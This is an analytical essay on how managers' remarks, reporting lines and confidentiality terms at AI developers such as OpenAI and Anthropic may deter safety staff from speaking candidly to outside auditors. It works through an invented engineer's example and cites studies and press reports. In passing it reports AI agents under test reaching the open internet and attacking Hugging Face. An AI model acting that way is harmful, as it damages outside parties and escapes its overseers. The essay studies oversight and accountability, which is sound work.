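Remarks differ in what they convey about the speaker's wishes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of remark | Example | What a listener may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Anyone who discusses this launch with the auditors is finished here." | Speaking will cost me my job |
| Joke | "Smile, everyone, the auditors are in today." | Perhaps nothing, perhaps that we are to put on a show |
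| Complaint about disloyalty | "I'd rather have heard that from you than from their report." | Accurate criticism counts as betrayal if it comes through an outsider |
| Praise for discretion | "Priya was superb. They left with nothing to write about." | People who tell auditors little do well here |
| Appeal to the company's survival | "One bad report now and the funding round is dead." | My honest answer could put colleagues out of work |
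| Vague warning about leaks | "Some of you have been far too open with outsiders." | Some unknown amount of contact is already too much |

A threat is the most frightening of these remarks, but it is also the easiest for a witness to report and for a court to assess (a later section covers the law). Praising an employee for discretion can similarly discourage colleagues from speaking to outsiders, without giving anyone a grievance to take to a regulator.

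If a manager appeals to the company's survival instead, an employee may hold back out of concern for her colleagues, even when she is certain that nobody would punish her. In the calculation, p stays at 1% but B shrinks, because she subtracts the harm to them from the good an honest answer would do. A promise not to retaliate would not help. She would need a reason to think that the company can survive a bad report, or that the risk she knows about is worse than a failed funding round.

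The effect of a remark also depends on who makes it. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless plays a key role in employees' silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this effect was significantly smaller among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. If the same is true of speaking to auditors, a manager who has visibly welcomed bad news for years can probably joke about auditors without much harm, while a new manager has not yet shown staff that openness.

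### Why a vague warning can silence more than a rule

Suppose that Anna could tell an auditor about ten separate matters, each worth 5 to her, and that L is 300 as before. The company now issues a clear rule that anyone who discusses the design of unreleased models will be dismissed. One of the ten matters falls under the rule, and she puts p at 50% for it. For the other nine p stays at 1%, so she keeps talking about them. If her manager says instead that some people have been "far too open", she can't tell which matters he means. She might raise p to only 2% for each, but her expected loss on each would then be 6, which is more than the 5 it is worth to her, so she would drop all ten.

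The example assumes all ten matters are worth the same to her, but more realistically, she would still report something grave. If she valued disclosure of a serious danger at 20, she would speak until p reached almost 7%. A vague warning therefore stops her reporting smaller doubts first, such as the shortened test or the result that nobody could reproduce. An auditor relies on these to judge whether the company's confidence is justified, but no single one seems worth a risk to the person who holds it.

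Employees could ask the manager what he meant, but asking suggests that they have something to tell, or have already told it. They therefore tend to work out the limit among themselves from rumours and recent dismissals, and it is prudent to assume a strict one. Staff at OpenAI can draw on the phrase "too much", which Balesni reports, and on a post reproduced by The Indian Express, in which Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

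A company may stay vague about why it dismissed someone because a precise explanation gives critics something to attack, while a vague one mostly harms the staff who have to interpret it. thezvi recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him very explicitly which action got him fired. thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the dismissals in 2026.

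A clear rule can still keep staff from speaking candidly. A rule that nobody may say anything to auditors without a manager's approval would suppress far more than a manager's muttered complaint would. Clear rules are therefore better than offhand remarks only if they are narrow.

### Experiments that change what a leader says

Surveys and interviews cannot show that a remark caused anyone's silence, because employees who distrust their managers may both speak less and remember a greater number of hostile remarks. Medical researchers have come closer to showing cause by randomly assigning people to hear different words.

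In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students each assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The students had first learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon told 28 of them things like "Your opinion is important." He told the other 27 things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." He then told each student to cut without burning, a deliberate mistake. The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

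That is a large difference for a few sentences to produce, and because the students were randomly assigned, their personalities are unlikely to explain it. But the trial had no group that heard neutral remarks, so the encouragement may explain as much of the gap as the discouragement. "Do what I say" is also an order, and much blunter than most offhand remarks. The students had to challenge the surgeon himself moments after hearing him. An employee interviewed by an auditor can speak days later, with the manager out of the room, though she has far more to lose than a student in a simulation.

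*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015) reports a second trial, which used a subtler remark. In it, 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units treated a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly worsened. The researchers told them that a foreign expert would be observing. The expert was neutral toward half of the teams, but the other half heard him say, among other things, that he couldn't say he was "impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel", according to Medical Xpress (2015). Three judges rated videos of the teams without knowing which had heard this. The insulted teams scored 2.6 on diagnosis and 2.8 on carrying out procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other teams. The researchers' analysis indicated that the diagnostic scores were lower partly because team members shared less information.

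The expert had not asked anyone to keep quiet, and nothing in the trial's summary suggests that he had any power over the doctors' and nurses' careers. His remark still seems to have reduced what they told each other, which suggests that a remark can impair communication without carrying a threat. However, the evidence that reduced sharing lowered the scores is weaker than the evidence that the insult did, because the researchers assigned the insult at random but only observed how much people shared. GeriPal, a medical blog, questions whether the harm came from the rudeness or from some other aspect of the expert's statements. The expert was also an outsider who had come to observe, so he was more like an auditor than a manager. Auditors who belittle a team's work may therefore be discouraging candour themselves.

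The two trials support the general claim that a leader's or observer's words can change what people say within minutes, but neither compared a vague warning with a clear rule or involved an auditor. It is an open question whether a joke in a Monday meeting still affects an interview on Friday.

### Altman's message about Helen Toner's paper

In one well-documented case, the head of an AI developer objected to criticism partly because a regulator was investigating the company. In October 2023 Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for which she had co-written a paper called "Decoding Intentions". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, "Decoding Intentions" criticised the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" in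 safety that it may have set off, and praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot.

Altman met Toner to complain about her paper and then described the meeting in an email to colleagues. The New York Times saw the email, and Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the newspaper that November that he said he had reprimanded her for the paper. He called it dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Altman thought regulators might take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems at OpenAI. He also tried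 to have Toner removed from the board. OpenAI said that Bloomberg's account differed significantly from Altman's recollection of his conversations with directors.

In the message, Altman complained about disloyalty and appealed to the company's interests. Colleagues who read it could infer that he judged criticism partly by how it would look to a regulator, and everyone else at OpenAI could infer the same once newspapers reported it. An employee the commission wanted to question would have had reason to keep that in mind.

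Even so, the case only partly resembles that of safety staff speaking to auditors. Toner was an unpaid director whose role was to oversee Altman, and he couldn't dismiss her on his own. He was objecting to a published academic paper, not to testimony, and a chief executive may reasonably worry that outsiders will read a director's opinion as inside knowledge. His objection also wasn't an offhand remark, since he put it in writing and followed it up. Toner defended the paper, and a few weeks later she voted with three other directors to remove Altman.

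Some evidence suggests that employees at the time were more cautious. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Bloomberg that employees approached board members warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Toner later said publicly that staff were "scared" to go against him, as Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* reports. OpenAI responded that Altman is "open to different points of view" and pointed to the senior leadership's unanimous request for his return. Neither Bloomberg's source nor Toner attributes the fear to any particular remark, and some of these employees spoke to the board despite their fear.

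Two other reported remarks from the same dispute were also aimed at directors. Hours after the board removed Altman, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the remaining directors on a video call that they were endangering the company's future and so violating their responsibilities, according to Metz and colleagues. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

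Nobody has shown that any of these remarks, or those the dismissed researchers reported in 2026, changed what a witness told an auditor or regulator. This would be hard to prove because a witness would have to admit to holding back. Journalists have covered OpenAI's internal disputes unusually closely, so the fact that all the examples come from there does not mean its managers are more careless than those elsewhere.

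### Reasons to doubt a large effect

Managers have to be able to warn staff about leaks such as the one that probably led to The Information's story on Astra. A company that couldn't talk to its staff about leaks would soon stop letting auditors in. Such a warning does little harm to candour if the manager says what it covers and what it doesn't. He could tell staff not to discuss the architecture of unreleased models outside approved channels, and add that they may tell the auditors anything else within the agreed scope, including that they think the launch is a mistake. The company loses little by adding this, and the addition keeps staff from applying the warning to everything they know.

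Many people in the industry, including safety staff, evidently criticise their employers in public without needing a manager's approval, which also counts against the idea that a passing remark is enough to silence people. While at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed the petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers (thezvi collected both posts). Earlier in 2026, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with what KJZZ calls dire warnings about the direction of the technology.

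Public dissent of this kind differs from answering an auditor, though. A petition signer expresses a general opinion and shares the risk with more than a thousand others, whereas someone who tells an auditor that the team cut a test from ten days to four reveals a specific fact that perhaps five people know, so the manager can guess who said it. The Anthropic researcher spoke while leaving the company, when an employer has less left to take away. And if Wang's guess is right, around nine in ten employees did not sign. Many of them presumably disagreed with the petition or never saw it, so their silence is weak evidence of fear, but the signatures are equally weak evidence of how the non-signers would answer an auditor.

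Remarks can also provoke people. When Kwon appealed to the company's survival, Toner told him that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. Eight of the 27 students refused to make the wrong cut right after the surgeon had told them to save their questions. In Anna's calculation, a remark that sounds to her like a cover-up might raise B as well as p. If B rose from 5 to 20 and p rose to 5%, the benefit of speaking would exceed the expected cost of 15, and she would tell the auditor more than before.

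These reactions might partly cancel out across a whole company, but they are less likely to in a particular inquiry, because only a few people know any given fact. If the remark has silenced the two engineers who ran the shortened test, the auditor gains little from twenty angry colleagues who have never heard of the test.

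## How rank and reporting lines affect the risk

An auditor can learn about Anna's shortened test from a single witness. Whether anyone mentions it depends on how many people know about it and how willing each of them is to speak. Senior people affect both, because they decide who works on sensitive projects and their remarks reach far more staff than a team lead's do.

### How many people know

Suppose that n people know a fact and each tells the auditor with probability q, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one speaks is

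1 − (1 − q)^n.

| People who know | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 47% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% |

If six people know a fact and each has a 50% chance of telling the auditor, the auditor will almost certainly hear it. A remark that cuts each person's chance of speaking to 10% lowers the auditor's chance of hearing the fact to just under 50%. If only two people know, the same remark lowers the auditor's chance from 75% to about 20%.

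AI developers have good reasons to restrict knowledge of their model designs, but the restrictions can also cover safety matters. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people working there, and that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, 2025).

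Restricting knowledge also lowers q, the chance that each person who knows will speak, because it makes a speaker easier to identify. Suppose a resentful manager guesses at random which of the people who knew talked to the auditor, and there is a 6% chance that he punishes the person he picks. A lone speaker's risk is then 1% if six people knew and 3% if two did. Anna keeps quiet if her risk exceeds about 1.7%, so she would speak if six people knew but not if only two did. If her colleagues reason the same way, cutting the group from six to two could reduce the auditor's chance of hearing from at least one of them from 98% to 19%. If q stayed the same, that chance would fall only to 75%.

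The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic if they have all heard the same remark. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole team takes a vice-president's joke as a warning, and that q is 0.1 for everyone if they do and 0.9 if they don't. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that all six stay silent rises from under 2% to almost 27%. The same reassuring answer from six people may therefore be much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations. Dependence can also help the auditor, since one frank colleague may encourage the rest.

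### What a superior can give or withhold

A team lead usually writes an employee's performance review, and more senior managers approve raises and promotions. Equity normally stops vesting when an employee is dismissed. A superior can also harm a researcher by giving them less of what their work requires, which is much harder to trace.

A safety researcher can't test a large model without computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Transformer reports that he complained the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Leike described a disagreement about priorities, not a punishment. But if an employee lost computing time after talking to an auditor, it would be hard for the employee or a court to tell which of the two was the cause.

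Approval to publish matters because researchers build their reputations outside the company through published papers. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, cited publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024, according to Obsolete. A superior can also keep someone off a sensitive project. Doing so hurts that person's career and leaves fewer people who could tell an auditor about the project.

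References count for more in a small labour market, where a hiring manager probably knows the applicant's last boss. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to their open letter. Safety staff might therefore next work for a rival developer, an auditor or a government body. An auditor may well value a reputation for candour, but a rival developer might worry that the applicant would be equally frank about its own models.

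### The same words from three people

Imagine that a superior says, "Let's not give the auditors more than they ask for."

If a team lead says this, it may be advice about saving time. Anna can ask him what he meant, and if she dislikes the answer, she can go to someone above him. But he knows who ran each test, so he is the person most likely to recognise her in an anonymous quotation.

A head of safety controls more of what Anna needs, including computing time and projects, and often understands the work well enough to guess who supplied a technical detail. Staff also expect the head of safety to defend them if another executive objects to what they told an auditor. If the head of safety seems uneasy about them speaking openly, staff may conclude that nobody senior will defend them.

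A chief executive probably doesn't know who ran the test. But his words affect the most people, because every manager below him can treat them as policy, including those who weren't there and heard a harsher version. Anna can't easily ask him what he meant, and inside the company only the board can overrule him. For the same reasons, he could do more than anyone else to encourage candour, though staff may wait to see whether their own managers follow his lead.

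### Evidence on leaders several levels up

In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) studied which leaders influence employees' views about speaking up. They conducted 89 interviews with employees at several levels of a multinational technology company, in two manufacturing units and two research and development units. They picked units with very different scores on questions about speaking up in a company-wide survey. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned "skip-level leaders", those two to five levels above them, nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

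*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, reports that when interviewees talked about immediate supervisors, they mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, mostly because they thought the supervisor couldn't do anything. With more senior leaders, fear was the more common reason for staying silent, and people who expected futility thought the leader wasn't interested. Much of the fear was a nearly automatic deference to authority, whatever the leader had done. A senior leader may therefore have to do more than a supervisor to make people feel equally safe.

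Senior leaders influenced staff through the stories people told about them, the policies they set, and direct contact. They met people several levels below them when solving problems and allocating resources. This suggests that a vice-president's joke in a team meeting can matter even if he rarely attends one. In the research units, divisional heads had the most influence because they could settle the units' main uncertainties. The equivalent at an AI developer may be the head of research or safety.

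The study also suggests that formal remedies such as hotlines, open-door policies and ombudspersons (officials who handle complaints independently) can make people feel less safe, because they imply that speaking up is dangerous. One interviewee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" An AI developer that sets up a special channel for talking to auditors could get the same reaction.

All these interviews took place in one company, and they recorded beliefs about speaking to superiors, not how employees answered outsiders. Later studies tested related ideas with surveys. *The relational antecedents of voice targeted at different leaders* (Liu, Tangirala and Ramanujam, 2013) used data from 237 employees, their supervisors and the supervisors' bosses. Employees tended to speak up to whichever leader they got on well with. A good relationship with the supervisor mattered more when the two leaders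 were close, and a good relationship with the supervisor's boss mattered more when they were not. So Anna's willingness to raise the shortened test may depend partly on how well her manager gets on with the vice-president.

MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2020), in *Who says there's a problem?*, examined warnings about threats, which are closer to what safety staff have to convey. In their study of 55 leaders and 214 employees, higher-ranking employees were more likely to prioritise such warnings. Leaders were also more interested in warnings from high-ranking employees they were not close to. To the researchers' surprise, employees with a good relationship with their leader sent fewer warnings. They suggest that organisations may contain "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders and leaders would pay little attention if they did. A junior engineer who runs safety tests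 could easily work in one. If that engineer's findings never reached senior staff, an auditor who questions only senior staff would miss them.

None of this shows that a senior leader's remark makes people stay silent. *Leadership in Layers* (Schilpzand, Nerona and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on skip-level leaders, found that the studies are mostly non-causal. The surgical experiment described earlier is better evidence of cause, but it involved a single leader in the same room.

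### Reporting structures compared

A company can organise safety work in several ways, and many companies combine them.

| Arrangement | How it may help candour | How it may harm candour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff report to the executive responsible for release | They learn about launch plans early and can influence them | The person who decides their promotion also bears the cost of a delay |
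| Safety staff have a separate line under a head of safety | Bad news about a model doesn't count against their boss's product | They may learn of decisions late, and their head still depends on the chief executive |
| A safety committee reviews risks | Several people hear a doubt, so one manager can't easily bury it | Committee members may be employees with superiors of their own |
| Safety staff can go directly to the board | Directors can overrule the chief executive | Executives may find out who went over their heads |

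In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

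Chen's reason for the change was that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). That is an advantage, and it would also give them more to tell an auditor. But a witness who says a model needed more testing may now be criticising work that the same vice-president is responsible for. Glaese reportedly wanted to protect intellectual property during the Hugging Face inquiry, which was legitimate, but her staff could take it as a reason to be cautious.

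The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks. In Constantin's view, no single team now has an overview of all the risks. If she is right, an auditor would have to question several people to learn what one person could previously have explained.

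In April 2025 OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leader serves for one year. The company says rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader who will soon return to an ordinary job has a reason not to offend future bosses. Obsolete reported that the framework describing the group didn't name its members, so an outsider couldn't use it to work out whom to question. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member of the board's separate Safety and Security Committee, but by September 2024 he had left it and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining as chair. These changes made the committee a more credible place to complain about Altman.

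Other developers have described different arrangements. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, let staff report breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. In April 2025 Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council whose co-chairs included its chief operating officer. A council led by someone that senior has the power to act on concerns, but an employee may hesitate to tell it that the company's leaders rushed a launch.

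### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Marcus (2026) names the reporters as Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. DT Next also published their article, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

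The employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. They also say that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

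Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it was strengthening security in research and testing but recognised "a need to move faster". The article doesn't quote him denying the email exchange.

The reporters saw the messages, so the account rests on more than the employees' memories. But the article describes the messages only briefly and doesn't identify the executives who replied. It also discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's own report on the breach gives the account some indirect support. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI reported that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that early signals "could have triggered an earlier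 response". This doesn't prove that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished either employee. The executives' reply could still discourage others, because it implied that a warning would not change the schedule, which in Detert and Treviño's terms makes speaking up futile. The two employees later described the exchange to journalists without authorisation, so people whose warnings have no effect inside a company may still speak to outsiders.

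According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar's questions about the breach did not mention the employees' warnings, and he and his colleagues complained about this in their October letter. Perhaps none of Casar's questions called for them. Even so, a regulator who relies on a company's written answers may never learn about a warning that its executives rejected.

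The article also reports that in July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a Slack channel shared with the firm that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. "We just felt like they were angry at us," one of the researchers said. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. According to OpenAI employees, Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Any employee who read the channel saw Stuckey's first reaction to unwelcome news, although his apology may have repaired some of the damage.

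### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the team that Leike co-led. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he disputes this and says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI's human resources department had given him a warning for an earlier memo to board members, which criticised the company's protection against theft by foreign powers. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

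The two accounts contradict each other, and no public document shows which is right. An employer can object to an employee sharing an internal document whether or not the employee has also written to the board. But if OpenAI treated the memo as an aggravating factor, as Aschenbrenner says, it punished him in part for telling directors something they needed to know. To test his account, one would need to know whether OpenAI had only warned other employees who shared similar documents.

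Direct access to the board is of limited use if executives learn who used it and still control that person's job. Directors can protect an employee by keeping their name confidential or insisting on reviewing any later dismissal. Neither is easy in a small company, where the content of a memo may reveal who wrote it. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal on model designs with a board member in 2026, but this did not save his job either.

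### The manager in the middle

Anna's manager set the four-day schedule, but he may have done so because the vice-president insisted on the launch date. He pressures his team when he tells them to "keep it brief" with the auditor, but he is also under pressure when the auditor questions him. He is often a more valuable witness than Anna because he knows who refused the extra six days.

If a safety manager took part in a vice-president's decision, an honest answer to an auditor exposes both the decision and his own part in it. If he blames the vice-president, he risks his promotion, and if he takes the blame himself, he misleads the auditor. A vague answer avoids both problems. US labour law also protects managers less than the people they supervise, as a later section explains.

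MacMillan and colleagues' findings suggest that people of higher rank are more willing to warn of threats and more likely to be heard. Managers can also soften a vice-president's remark by telling their team that it doesn't apply to honest answers. Their willingness to do so may depend largely on whether they expect support from anyone above them.

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches. When he left in 2026, he openly criticised the company, writing that its "culture is broken" and describing its work as "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. Someone in his position could have told an auditor a great deal about how OpenAI produced those reports, but it is not known whether he would have been as blunt while he still worked there.

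### The official contact for auditors

An official contact talks to auditors as part of the job, as Korbak did with METR. The contact can be at more risk than colleagues, even though nobody can object to the conversations as such, because the contact has far more of them and any one may later look like a mistake. If each conversation has a 0.5% chance of including something the employer will hold against the speaker, the risk is about 1% for a colleague who has two conversations and about 26% for a contact who has 60.

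The contact also faces conflicting expectations. Auditors want the contact to quickly supply context that the documents lack, while colleagues in security want the contact to say as little as possible about model designs. The contact has seconds to decide whether a detail explains the incident or gives away a secret, and the company can review that decision months later, knowing what has leaked since.

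Auditors often rely on their contact at the company to tell them which records exist and who else is worth questioning. If the contact becomes guarded, auditors may miss those records and people as well as getting less complete answers. An employer can reduce this risk by writing down in advance which subjects and channels the contact's job covers, so that any later dispute is about whether the contact broke a written rule.

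## Confidentiality rules and the terms on which auditors hear staff

Suppose Anna, the engineer in the invented example, decides to tell the auditor that her team cut the ten-day test to four days. The public will read about it only if her contract lets her discuss the test and she can reach the auditor through a channel the company accepts. The auditor must also have the right to use what she said, and the company must leave it in the report after reviewing it. The company can block her statement at any of these points without disciplining anyone, and she may never find out where it was blocked.

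### OpenAI's agreements and the call for a right to warn

Exit agreements can stop former employees from speaking freely, even though the company no longer controls their promotions or projects. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, reported that it barred people who left from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives", according to her summary as reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. It also barred them from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

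In Anna's calculation, her possible loss L should fall once she has left and owns her vested shares. The exit agreement kept L high for life. It also prevented a former employee who declined to talk to an auditor from explaining why.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the terms they had signed. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. The company also said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it.

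These changes freed people to give opinions but not to reveal the company's secrets. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Under such a clause, an employer that always consented would still learn who was about to speak to a regulator. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

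In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to drop contract terms that bar staff from criticising the company over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

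Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this last request invited dangerous disclosures. A safety researcher may know how to get round a model's safeguards, or how to build a more capable model, and can misjudge what is safe to publish. A broad right to publish might also make other teams wary of inviting safety staff to meetings, which would leave safety staff with less information to share. The signatories had partly anticipated the objection by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

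Using an external auditor with a duty of secrecy is a compromise between the two positions. An employee can disclose a confidential fact to someone able to judge its importance, and the public learns the auditor's conclusion but not the fact itself. Whether this works depends on the terms developers give auditors.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. It encourages staff to share information with METR's six researchers, but according to Infobae, it excludes customer data, information covered by lawyer–client privilege, and details of model architecture (a model's internal design).

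Anna's shortened test would fall into none of these categories, so at Anthropic she could presumably describe it without asking anyone. Privilege could complicate this if the company's lawyers were already looking into the test. Under US law, privilege covers what she told the lawyers but not the underlying facts, which she could still give to METR. But few engineers know this, and a cautious one would probably avoid the subject.

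Excluding architecture is a bigger problem because some of the most serious safety concerns are about it, including the opaque designs that Balesni and Greenblatt wanted developers to avoid. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators can also work for other developers. The company generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. An employee who believes a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable could tell METR she is worried, but she would need approval to explain why. The people who approve requests would then know she had doubts about the design.

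METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly if METR is willing to complain. In METR's pilot with four developers earlier in 2026, the developers approved which non-public facts METR could publish, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions. METR also gave the developers a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without a public announcement.

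Other auditors at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, which CNA and Clubic describe in similar terms.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, and the evaluator can dispute redactions publicly |
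| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. New evaluators have fewer rights until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it makes an employee's chance of being heard depend on the auditor's record rather than on how serious the subject is. A biologist who tells SecureBio about a weak safeguard can be less sure that the public will learn of it than an engineer who tells METR about a weak monitoring tool.

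Anthropic may have arrived at the METR terms late. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on. The company told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published.

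### When the company reports what its staff think

A company can also change the meaning of staff opinion before an auditor hears it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, arguing that the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic's tests had mostly become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

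METR reviewed that part of the report and noted that one respondent "never directly answered" that the model was less than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR wrote its review assuming that Anthropic would correct the risk report to make this clear.

One answer out of 16 does not overturn the conclusion, and nothing suggests that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose. Someone may have read a vague reply as agreement. But a reader of the risk report could not have spotted the mistake, and the respondent might not have noticed it either. METR could spot it because Anthropic had given METR details of its follow-up with participants. An auditor who receives only a company's summary of staff views cannot correct such a mistake, however freely the staff spoke.

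### OpenAI's control over earlier reports

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to claims about their capabilities and safeguards. An auditor working to this definition may need staff to explain a result, but because the definition centres on the model, the auditor has less obvious grounds for asking whether a manager shortened a test.

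METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its summary of the work. Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but a communications department exists partly to protect the company's reputation, so requiring its approval goes beyond what is needed to protect secrets.

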